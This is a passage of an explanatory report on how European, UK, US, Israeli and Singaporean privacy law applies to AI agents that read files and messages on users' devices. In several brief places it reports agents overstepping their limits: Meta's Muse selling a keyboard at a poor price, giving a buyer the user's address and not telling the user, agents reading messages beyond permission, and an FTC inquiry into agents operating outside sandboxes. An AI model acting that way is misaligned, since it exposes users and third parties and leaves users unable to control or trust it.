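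An agent with equally broad permissions can follow a narrower rule. For example, OpenAI says that with its Messages plugin, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them. According to Fortune, OpenAI also says ChatGPT does not index the user's messages. In Meta's reply to Aten, Singleton gave no such limit and said that Muse syncs Messages data once the user permits it.

The same distinction applies to what an agent discloses. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* recounts a user's complaint that he asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and later learned that it had accepted a poor price and told the buyer where he lived. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard but left without it because Muse had not told the user that anyone was coming. A buyer collecting an item needs the address only after the seller has accepted the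 price and agreed to the visit.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default. If those interactions include text from the messages Muse reads to carry out a user's request, then what Robles and the employee's sister wrote to someone who had installed the app could have become training data.

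## Who is responsible under European and UK privacy law?

When an agent on a user's phone reads a message from the user's sister, the GDPR gives the sister rights only against a person or company that the GDPR binds. If the user runs the agent for private purposes, that is usually the provider alone, though it may be nobody if the agent sends nothing to any company. If the user runs it for work, it is usually the employer, with the provider acting on the employer's behalf. A separate EU rule restricts access to people's devices and can apply to a provider whatever its role under the GDPR.

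### The household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone who kept an address book on a computer would be a controller with duties to everyone in it. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples. It also says the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial work.

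The EU's Court of Justice has read the household exemption narrowly, in cases about the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR and had almost the same wording. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a parish teacher in Sweden had built web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. The Court held that the exemption covers private and family life but not publication to an indefinite number of people.

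*Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014) concerned a Czech man who mounted a camera under the eaves of his house after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. The camera also recorded the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. He wanted only to protect his family, but the Court held that filming a public space, even partly, is not a purely household activity. In *Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17, 2018), Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The Court held that the household exemption did not cover the notes because door-to-door preaching is directed outward from the private setting.

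An agent that opens a private letter to complete a private task does none of these things. In *Ryneš*, the Court also said that correspondence and address books stay within the exemption even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. A tenant whose agent opens a chat with their sister while looking for a payslip is therefore probably exempt, even if the chat is very sensitive.

Sending the chat to a provider's data center probably does not end the household exemption. The chat goes to one company under contract, not to an indefinite number of people, and Recital 18 assumes that people use outside services for household purposes. The exemption would end if the user had the agent publish a family history that included living relatives' medical details.

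The exemption for "purely" personal or household activity does not cover work. A freelance translator whose agent sorts clients' contracts is a controller for those contracts, even if they are in the same Downloads folder as her holiday photos. The word "purely" leaves little room for mixed tasks, so asking the agent to tidy that folder could make her a controller for part of what it reads.

### When several parties share control

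A provider cannot rely on its users' household exemption. Under the last sentence of Recital 18, the GDPR applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for household processing. This covers only suppliers that already meet the definition of controller or processor in Article 4, so it does not cover a company that sells filing cabinets.

Several parties can also be controllers of the same processing. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), a German training company had a Facebook page, and Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices to produce statistics, which the company received only in anonymous form. The Court still held the company jointly responsible with Facebook, because its page gave Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies and the company could choose the criteria for the statistics. The Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible,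 and that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller.

*Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019) concerned an online clothing shop that had put Facebook's Like button on its site. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The shop had made this collection and transfer of data possible and gained publicity from it. The Court looked at each operation separately and held that the shop shared control of collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but did not control what Facebook did with it afterward.

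For an agent, the controller has to be identified separately for searching the disk, sending a file, storing the transcript and any later training. One company may be a processor for some of these operations and a controller for others. Contracts usually assign the roles, but regulators and courts look at who actually makes the decisions.

| Set-up | User or employer | Developer or provider | How sure |
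|---|---|---|---|
| Home user, model wholly on the laptop | User exempt | Developer neither | Very |
| Home user, cloud agent | User exempt | Provider a controller for its own uses, and probably for the reading | Very for its own uses, fairly for the reading |
| Employee, agent chosen by the employer | Employer a controller, employee neither | Provider a processor, but a controller for its own uses | Very |
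| Open-source agent, developer receives no data | Home user exempt, business user a controller | Developer probably neither | Fairly |

### Home users

If the agent software and the model both run on the laptop, the developer does not process the payslip. But if the software sends back crash reports containing file names, or copies transcripts to the developer's servers, the developer receives personal data and decides what to do with it.

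If the software sends nothing, the sister has nobody to complain to under the GDPR about the agent reading her chat. This is a limited concern because her words have stayed on the device she sent them to, and the exemption would also cover the user rereading them.

The provider of a cloud agent receives the chat and is a controller for whatever it does with it for its own purposes, such as training models, looking for abuse or keeping transcripts longer than the user needs them. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe themselves as controllers for consumer accounts. The same reasoning applies to unprompted messages like those from Muse, which Meta's built-in prompts trigger between sessions. The user has not asked for anything at that moment, so the purpose is largely Meta's.

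The provider's role is less certain when the agent reads files to carry out a request. A provider could argue that it is the user's processor because, like an email host, it only follows the user's instructions. But the user may not have chosen any of the files. In 2020, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued guidelines that reserve decisions about the "essential means" of processing for the controller, including which data to process and for how long. With a cloud agent, the provider's model picks the files, and the provider's engineers decide how widely it searches by default.

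Treating the provider as a processor would also leave the sister without a remedy. Requests for access or erasure go to the controller, and here the only controller would be a user whom the GDPR exempts. The Court of Justice has defined "controller" broadly so that people get effective and complete protection, and it would probably try to avoid this result. The provider is therefore probably a controller for the reading too, although the Court has not ruled on this.

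*Wirtschaftsakademie* suggests that the user may be a joint controller with the provider. Someone who connects an agent to her messages lets the provider read what her friends wrote, much as the training company in that case gave Facebook access to its visitors. If she is acting privately, the household exemption exempts her from a controller's duties. It would not cover the freelance translator's work for clients. Article 26 would require her, as a joint controller, to agree with the provider on who answers her clients' questions.

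### Employees

An employer that chooses an agent, decides what staff may use it for and gives it access to company files is a controller. The provider is its processor and needs a contract under Article 28 that limits it to acting on the employer's documented instructions. An employee who uses the agent as instructed is neither a controller nor a processor.

The employer does not avoid responsibility just because the provider wrote the contract and chose the default settings. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, a customer who accepts a standard service on the supplier's terms can still be the controller. An employer that lets an agent search an entire laptop has therefore made a decision about access, even if it only kept the default setting.

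Private files on a work laptop make it harder to identify the controller. If the agent opens an employee's hospital letter while searching for an invoice, the employer is probably the controller for that access, even though it never wanted the letter. If the employee asks the same agent to find the letter for an insurance claim, the purpose is private and the household exemption may cover the employee. If the employer keeps the agent's transcripts, it would still have to consider what happens to the letter afterward.

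Employees also install agents that nobody has approved. An employee who uses one to copy customer records for a private venture becomes a controller. But if the employee uses it to finish a work report faster, they are still doing the employer's work, so the employer probably remains the controller and may have sent customer data to a provider with which it has no contract.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. This would apply to a provider that trained its own models on an employer's files against the employer's instructions.

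### Open-source agents and the Dutch warning

On February 12, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned against using the open-source agent OpenClaw and similar systems. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* (2026) reports that users give such an agent full access to their computer and programs, including email and files. The authority cited major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorized remote access. It advised people to keep these agents off systems that hold sensitive data, and said that running an agent locally does not make it secure.

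An attacker who takes over a local agent can read everything the agent can, so keeping the files away from companies does not fully solve the privacy problem. The household exemption does not restrain or protect the attacker, but it does mean that a home user has no GDPR duty to secure the friends' letters on the disk. The authority's advice is therefore not binding on home users, but a business that ignored it could breach its duty to keep personal data secure.

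The developer of such an agent is probably neither controller nor processor, but lack of access to the data is not enough to establish this. In *Jehovan todistajat*, the Court held that the religious community could share control of its members' notes without seeing them, because it organized and encouraged the preaching. In *IAB Europe* (C-604/22, 2024), it held that an advertising trade body could be a joint controller of data about people's consent choices. The body had written the rules its members followed to record those choices, and it had its own interest in the result.

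An open-source developer also writes rules, such as the default list of folders an agent may search. But the religious community and the trade body each promoted a particular kind of processing for their own ends, whereas the developer usually has no interest in a given user's payslip, cannot bind the people who download the code and may not know who they are. A developer that ran a paid service on top of the code would have a weaker argument that it is not responsible.

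Many people who run an open-source agent connect it to a cloud model through their own account, so the model's operator receives the file contents and the agent's developer does not. The operator is normally a processor for business customers. It may also call itself a processor for home users, which again leaves the sister without a controller who must answer her.

A Dutch parliamentary paper, available through the monitoring service 1848, lists unclear responsibility for an AI assistant's actions as a risk. The GDPR does little to clarify this for local software. Recital 78 says only that product makers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

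The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, will fill part of this gap. When it applies in full, which is due in December 2027, it will require manufacturers to design products that process only the data necessary for their intended purpose, even if the manufacturer never receives that data. The Act excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it would cover a paid local agent but not a volunteer open-source project.

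### The device access rule

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, here called the device access rule, is the source of Europe's cookie banners. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice* (2023) points out that it applies to more than cookies. The rule requires the user's consent for storing information on a device or for "the gaining of access to information already stored" there. In *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019), the Court of Justice held that the rule protects information whether or not it is personal data, so it covers a folder of recipes as well as a payslip.

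The rule applies to whoever gains access, so a provider cannot avoid it by showing that it is only a processor. But the rule protects the person using the device, and only the consent of the phone's user or subscriber counts, so the sister whose message is on the phone has no say under it.

In the final version of its Guidelines 2/2023, the EDPB (2024) explains which technical operations the rule covers. In its view, an organization gains access when it actively takes steps to obtain information from a device, regardless of who put the information there. Usually, the organization sends the device an instruction and receives the information back. A cloud agent's tool calls fit this description closely, because the provider's servers send them and the provider's software returns the results.

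Sending a summary instead of the file would probably not avoid the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)* (2024) lists local processing among the techniques covered. On the EDPB's reading, software that analyzes information on the device and sends the result to a server also gives the recipient access. If nothing leaves the laptop, no outside party gains access and the rule probably does not apply.

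A provider could reply that the agent is the user's tool, and that an email company does not gain access to a laptop when someone attaches a payslip to an email. This argument is persuasive if the user names the file. It is weaker if the user grants access to the whole disk and the provider's model selects which files to open, because the user may not learn which files have left the machine.

The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the courts. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) objects to their "very wide reading" of storage, information and access, which it says may have unintended consequences. The Court of Justice has yet to apply the rule to an AI agent. But the rule's wording readily supports the EDPB here, since reading files on someone's computer is a more obvious case of access than many of the tracking techniques that prompted the guidelines.

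The rule also affects which regulator can act. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads most cross-border cases. For many American technology companies, that is the Irish authority. The ePrivacy Directive has no such arrangement, so in December 2020 the French authority was able to fine Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies without waiting for regulators in other countries. It could presumably do the same if an agent read files on French users' computers without a valid basis.

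### How far a user's request stretches

A provider does not need consent if access is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. Guidelines 2/2023 do not cover this exception. The fullest official guidance is a 2012 opinion on cookies by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Under that opinion, the exception applies only if the user has explicitly requested a specific function and that function does not work without the cookie.

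Opening a payslip to complete a rental form meets both conditions. Listing the Documents folder to find the payslip probably does too, because an agent that doesn't know where the file is cannot otherwise do what the user asked. Also searching the user's messages is harder to defend if the payslip was likely to be in Documents. These judgments depend on what "necessary" means when nobody knows in advance which steps a task will require.

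Unprompted help does not fit the exception well. A user who asked for tide times has not explicitly requested a reminder to answer her sister. If a provider offered reminders as a separate feature, a user who switched it on would have requested that service. But a feature described only as making the agent more helpful would hardly count as a specific function. Usage statistics and model training fall outside the exception because the agent can complete the rental form without them.

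Where the exception does not apply, the provider needs consent that meets the GDPR's standard. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Granting Full Disk Access alone probably does not meet this standard, because Apple's settings do not show users what the provider will do with the contents. The provider could explain this on its own screen.

Under this rule, a European user in Jason Aten's position would have a good case. If he had granted Full Disk Access for finding documents but declined to connect Messages, he would not have consented to the reading of his messages or requested a service that required it. The GDPR requires the controller to prove consent, so the provider would have to show that he had consented.

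### The UK rules

The UK GDPR contains the same household exemption, in Article 2(2)(a), and the same definitions of controller and processor. The Court of Justice decided *Lindqvist*, *Ryneš*, *Jehovan todistajat*, *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID* before the end of 2020, when EU law stopped applying in the UK, and these decisions remain part of UK law unless a higher court departs from them. *IAB Europe* came later, so a British court may consider it but need not follow it.

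A county court applied similar reasoning to a consumer device in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021). A man had installed a video doorbell and cameras, some of which picked up a neighbor's movements and conversations. The judge treated him as a controller and found that he had breached the UK GDPR, partly because the microphones could pick up speech so far from his property. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a private person can lose the exemption because of how far a product records by default. This could also matter for an agent that listened to or filmed people outside the home.

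In the UK, regulation 6 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, as rewritten by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, prohibits a person from gaining access to information on a user's device unless an exception applies. Gaining access now includes instigating it, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that the user's own laptop, rather than the provider, accessed the information.

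The exceptions include consent and access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The UK text omits the word "explicitly", which might help a provider whose agent infers what the user wants. However, the Act's examples of strictly necessary access are much narrower than a search of the disk. They include preventing fraud, detecting technical faults and remembering a user's selections. The Act also raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to the UK GDPR level of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

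### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The proposal did not change the household exemption or the definitions of controller and processor, but it would have split the device access rule. A new Article 88a of the GDPR would have covered access to personal data on an individual's device, while the ePrivacy Directive continued to cover other information. An agent often has to open a file to find out which kind of information it contains.

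The member states rejected the split. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to Rijo's *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (2026), the position keeps the rule in Article 5(3), still covers all "information" and lists six purposes that need no consent. Access without consent must be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one of these purposes. Later processing may rely on the exception only if it has the same purpose. A provider that read a payslip to complete a form could therefore not rely on the exception to train a model on the payslip.

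One of the six purposes is providing a service the user has expressly requested. The Council's text extends this to the service's functions (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and providers might argue that searching the disk is one of an agent's functions. The double test would still apply, so the new wording probably helps providers more with features that are plainly part of the request than with unprompted suggestions.

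The Council's position also addresses providers as controllers. According to Cornelißen, a new article would confirm that companies may process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI systems, on the basis of a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights and let people object. Special categories of data, such as health data, could be present in training data only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found where technically possible.

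That exception may not cover what an agent reads during a task. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, says in its preamble the exception should not cover special categories of data collected through prompts while an AI system is in use. File contents that an agent adds to its context window are not prompts in the everyday sense, but they reach the model in the same way. The same draft would have extended the duty of data protection by design to processors. Today that duty falls on the employer when an employer chooses the agent. If the final law extends it, the agent's provider would have its own duty to build in limits on what the agent reads.

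White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council also dropped the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The Council would instead treat pseudonymized data, meaning data with direct identifiers removed, as not personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people concerned. Cornelißen adds that this would not release processors from the GDPR. The change would rarely matter for whole documents, because a payslip or a chat usually names the people in it.

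None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The two institutions must then agree on a text. The Council would give member states 24 months after that text enters into force to put the new device access rule into national law, so on this timetable they would not have to apply it before 2029.

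## What do the laws of the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal law that limits companies to the personal data they need. State privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, impose some limits. California's limit depends on what people would reasonably expect a company to do with their data, and Maryland's depends on which product they requested. Regulators in Israel and Singapore have published non-binding advice on agents.

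### Federal gaps and state laws

Some federal laws limit the use and disclosure of data, but only in particular industries. HIPAA, the health privacy law, generally requires hospitals and insurers to use and disclose no more of a patient's record than necessary. It binds those organizations and their contractors, so it does not protect a copy of a hospital letter in the patient's own Downloads folder.

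By November 2025, 19 states had passed privacy laws "in lieu of a federal standard", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* (2025). Most of these laws let a company collect data for the purposes it discloses or compatible ones, and require consent for anything more, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Contextualizing Maryland's New Data Privacy Act* (2025). A provider can therefore often collect more data by describing its purposes more broadly. State privacy laws apply to businesses, usually above a certain size, so a home user who runs an agent has no duties under them.

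### California's test of reasonable expectations

Under section 1798.100(c) of California's Civil Code, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, a business may collect, use, retain and share personal information only in ways that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purposes. The statute defines collecting to include accessing, so a provider collects a payslip when the agent software sends the text to the provider's servers. If the agent and its model run entirely on the laptop and send nothing back, the developer collects nothing.

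Section 7002 of the state privacy agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026) sets out how to apply this test. The purpose must first match the reasonable expectations of the person whose data the business collects. Those expectations depend on factors such as the person's relationship with the business, the kind and amount of data, and how clearly the business explained its purpose. For example, users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location.

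Another example in the regulations is closer to a disk search. A communication app asks for a user's contact list so the user can call one person. The user likely expects the business to use the list only to connect that call. Similarly, someone who grants Full Disk Access so an agent can find a payslip probably expects the provider to use that access to find the payslip, not to look for column ideas in their messages.

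Even for an expected purpose, the data must be necessary and proportionate. That depends on the minimum information the purpose needs, the possible harm to people and any safeguards, such as automatic deletion. In the hypothetical mortgage search, the agent found the same papers when limited to two folders, which suggests it didn't need to search the whole disk. The provider could reply that it didn't know which folders to search until the user named them. If the extra data included a psychiatric report, the possible harm would count against the provider, though prompt deletion would help its case.

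The business needs consent to process personal data for a purpose that people would not expect and that is not compatible with the original one. People can normally withdraw this consent at any time. The necessity test still applies after they consent. If a user agrees to unprompted suggestions about work, for example, the provider may collect only the data it needs for that added purpose.

### Maryland's test of the requested product

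The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide "a specific product or service requested by the consumer to whom the data pertains" (Counsel Stack reproduces the text). Morgan Lewis notes that this limit applies even if the consumer has consented to broader collection.

For a disk search, the result depends on what counts as the product. If the product is a general-purpose assistant, the provider can argue that almost any file might help. If each request is a separate service, the provider may collect only what it needs to find the mortgage papers. The word "specific" supports the narrower reading. *Data Privacy in Maryland*, from the Maryland Attorney General, advises businesses to judge necessity by what a reasonable consumer would expect them to do with the data, which brings the test closer to California's.

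A provider might also get around the limit on consent by offering a product that requires broad reading. A user who switches on a feature that reads all messages to suggest replies has requested that service, which requires the messages. As under the European device access rule, the provider's argument is stronger if the user chose the feature separately.

The words "to whom the data pertains" raise another problem. If a user asks an agent to summarize a chat with a sister who lives in Maryland, the provider collects data about the sister, who requested nothing. A literal reading of the Act would prohibit this, but it would also stop an email company from storing a message for its recipient. A court would probably look for a less strict reading.

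### Sensitive data in the two states

Maryland allows a company to collect, process or share sensitive data only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for the requested product. Consent does not relax this limit, so a provider could not use a consent box to justify training a model on sensitive files if the requested service did not need the training.

States differ on which files are sensitive. Union membership, which a payslip may show, is sensitive in California but is not on Maryland's list. California also treats the contents of mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. An agent's provider is not the intended recipient of a message to the user from their sister, so California treats the message as sensitive whatever it is about.

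The Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on commercial law defines consumer health data as data that a controller "uses to identify" someone's physical or mental health status. A provider could argue that its agent opened a psychiatric report by mistake and did not use it for anything. The attorney general could answer that a model that has processed the diagnosis has already identified the patient's condition. The "uses to identify" requirement does not apply to data revealing religion or immigration status, so a misplaced visa letter may have clearer protection than the psychiatric report.

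California applies the same necessity test to sensitive data as to other data. People can also tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive data, but only if the business uses the data to infer things about them. This right would therefore matter more for an agent that builds a long-term profile of its user than for one that opens a bank statement to copy a balance.

### Which companies the state laws cover

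| | California | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Data must be necessary for | A purpose that people expect, a compatible disclosed purpose or one they consented to | A specific product or service that the person requested |
| Sensitive data | Same test, with a right to limit some uses | Strictly necessary for the requested product, and no sale |
| Size of company | Revenue above $26.625 million; or buys, sells or shares the data of 100,000 people or households; or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data | Handled the data of 35,000 residents in the previous year, or of 10,000 if more than 20% of revenue came from selling data |
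| Protects people acting as employees | Yes | No |
| Enforcer | CPPA and the attorney general | Attorney general |

A company has to meet only one of its state's size tests to be covered. In California, "sharing" means disclosing data for advertising based on people's activity across businesses, so sending a file to a model is not by itself sharing. Large providers easily exceed the revenue threshold, but a start-up that earns $5 million and does not trade in data would fall outside California's law.

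The same start-up could reach Maryland's threshold with few customers, because the law counts everyone whose data the company handled. If 1,000 users in Maryland let an agent read their messages, and each had messages from 35 different residents, the company would have handled data about 36,000 people. (The count leaves out data handled only to complete a payment.)

Maryland's Act took effect on October 1, 2025, but applies only to processing from April 1, 2026, according to Manatt's *Maryland Law Raises Bar on Sensitive Data, Data Minimization and Children’s Privacy*. Penalties can reach $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeated one. Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving a company 60 days to fix an alleged violation before taking action, as Kelley Drye's *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)* explains.

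Neither law lets a user sue because an agent read too much. Maryland's gives individuals no right to sue, and California's lets them sue only over certain data breaches. But California's attorney general has enforced the purpose rule. In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims, including one that it gave advertisers the titles of articles suggesting that a reader had a particular illness.

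### The Path case and deceptive collection

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition requires a company to collect only what it needs.

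The closest precedent for an agent that reads more than its user chose to share is the 2013 case against Path, a social networking app. Its "Add Friends" feature offered three options, including finding friends from the phone's contacts. The FTC alleged that even if the user had not selected that option, Path collected the whole address book, including names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth. It did so when the user first opened the new version and at each later sign-in. Path's privacy policy listed only technical details, such as IP address and browser type, as information it collected automatically.

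Path settled without admitting a violation. It agreed to set up a privacy program, undergo independent assessments every other year for 20 years and stop misrepresenting how it handled personal information. It also paid an $800,000 fine. Orrick's *FTC Assesses $800,000 Fine Against Mobile App Operator* (2013) explains that the fine was based on the children's privacy law, because Path had collected data from about 3,000 children without their parents' consent. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so a provider that misled only adults might not be fined.

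Apple responded to the address book scandal by requiring apps in iOS 6 to ask permission before accessing contacts, calendars, photos and other data, according to MacRumors' *Path Reaches Settlement with FTC Over Address Book Privacy Concerns* (2013). This change may have done more for iPhone users in general than the settlement with a single company.

The Path case would help a user whose agent ignored a setting. If Muse read Jason Aten's messages after he declined the Messages connector, the facts would resemble those the FTC alleged against Path. The case would help much less against a provider that openly asks for the whole disk and then reads more than a task needs. The precedent can also put companies that promise restraint at greater legal risk than companies that promise nothing. OpenAI, for example, has said that ChatGPT reads Apple messages only when a request calls for them, and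 the FTC could treat a breach of that promise as deception.

Disclosing data collection only in the fine print may not protect a company from a claim of deception. In 2009, the FTC alleged that Sears had deceived customers who installed its research software. Sears told them the software would track their "online browsing", but it also collected details from bank statements and prescription records that they viewed online. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a long license agreement. A provider that discloses its agent's access to private files only in a similar agreement could face the same claim.

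### Unfairness and the 2026 investigation

The FTC can bring an unfairness case even when a company has broken no promise. In 2012, it brought one against DesignerWare, whose software let rental stores secretly capture screenshots, keystrokes and webcam pictures from rented laptops. Some of the screenshots showed medical records and bank statements. The renters could not avoid monitoring they did not know about. A person who installs an agent and grants it access has more control than those renters did. Substantial injury is also harder to show if a model processes a private letter but nobody reads or misuses it.

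The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a strict view of that injury requirement. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes Ferguson's 2024 dissent from a case against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson objected to penalizing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC later canceled the order under his leadership. But in September 2026, he rejected the idea that companies could avoid liability by blaming their agents. This suggests the FTC would hold a provider responsible for what its agent did, but would probably want evidence of harm before calling an agent's unneeded reading unfair.

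The FTC is investigating several AI companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year. (METR is an organization that evaluates AI models.) An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to say more (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes that the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumer data and agents that operated outside their sandboxes.

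On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which attributes these details to Axios' unnamed source. The FTC could use the documents to compare the companies' privacy promises with what their agents did, as it did with Path. But the reports focus on safety incidents, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an agent reading a user's files when it didn't need to.

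The FTC's other recent AI privacy case does not fill that gap. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an AI "active listening" marketing service. The FTC alleged that the firms had deceived their own customers about the service.

Hacking law is also a poor fit. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified to the Senate that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not extend easily to agents because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Incidental exposure would rarely meet that requirement.

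### Advice from Israel and Singapore

Israel's Privacy Protection Authority (2026) addressed excessive access in its July 2026 document *המלצות להתנהלות הציבור בשימוש אישי בסוכני בינה מלאכותית* ("Recommendations for the public on the personal use of AI agents"). In one example, a user wants an agent to sort incoming email from the past two years, when the user was studying for a master's degree. The agent instead analyzes all 15 years of the mailbox, including sent messages and drafts, and uses what it finds to sort future mail. The authority blames such over-collection on broad connection settings, excess permissions and a failure to filter the data first.

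The authority recommends giving an agent only the information its task needs, and only for as long as the task takes. A user preparing a 2025 tax return could tell the agent to check only that year's email and skip messages from family, or could keep invoices in a separate mailbox and connect only that one. An agent that schedules meetings could see when the user is free without seeing what the appointments are. The authority also suggests giving the agent read-only permissions, processing data temporarily without training on it, and logging what the agent accessed, when and why. Before starting, the agent could list the sources it plans to use and wait for approval.

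The separate mailbox is probably the most reliable of these measures because the agent never connects to the private one, whereas an instruction to skip family messages works only if the agent follows it. A disk is harder to divide than a mailbox, which a user can filter by date or sender.

The document is non-binding advice on personal use and leaves organizations' binding duties under Israel's Privacy Protection Law unchanged. Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025) reports that an amendment bringing the law closer to European standards took effect on August 14, 2025. In April 2025, the authority published a separate text for organizations. EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025) describes that text as the authority's interpretation of the law for AI systems and the intended basis for enforcement. The authority still called it a draft in July 2026, but an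 organization that ignored it would be taking a risk.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends that organizations limit an agent to the tools and data its task requires. The country's Personal Data Protection Act is binding and allows organizations to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Like the GDPR, the Act exempts individuals acting in a personal or domestic capacity, so it would apply to a company that lets an agent search its customers' files but not to someone who lets one search their own family's letters.

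## How much access is necessary for an open-ended task?

Data minimization compares what an organization reads with what its purpose requires. For a local agent, the purpose is often a sentence the user has just typed, such as "get my mortgage papers together", and the agent may not know which files matter until it has looked at some of them. But it can start with very little information and open more only when it finds a reason to, and European law offers good support for judging its search by that standard.

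The EU's Court of Justice generally treats data processing as necessary only if no less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the purpose as effectively. In *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025), a French railway company required people who bought tickets online to give a title, "Monsieur" or "Madame". The Court held that the company did not need the title to perform the contract, because it could address customers politely without one. The company knew what data it would collect and could have assessed whether it was necessary before building the form, whereas an agent has to make that judgment about a file it has not read.

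Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* recommends that companies assess every field and data feed an agent can access before they deploy it. A procurement agent, for example, may need only a supplier's risk score, not entire litigation files. This approach suits a company that knows its own databases, but a provider cannot assess the folders on a customer's laptop in advance. Minssen's *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* describes open-ended goals as a fundamental challenge to laws that rely on assumptions about consent and purpose limitation. That challenge is real, but a provider can still assess how its agent searches.

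### Three unsolved problems

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems, taken from a Google report by Bagdasarian and colleagues, that make data minimization difficult for agents.

The semantic boundary problem is the difficulty of working out what data a plain-language request requires. A request for "mortgage papers" does not specify how many months of bank statements the lender wants, or whether a partner's payslips count. The lender's checklist would settle much of this, so an agent that fetched it first could narrow its search before reading anything private.

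Other boundaries depend on the user and the goal behind the request. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel service but still allow too much for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, point out that whether an agent should delete an email can depend on its contents and on whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or just clear out junk.

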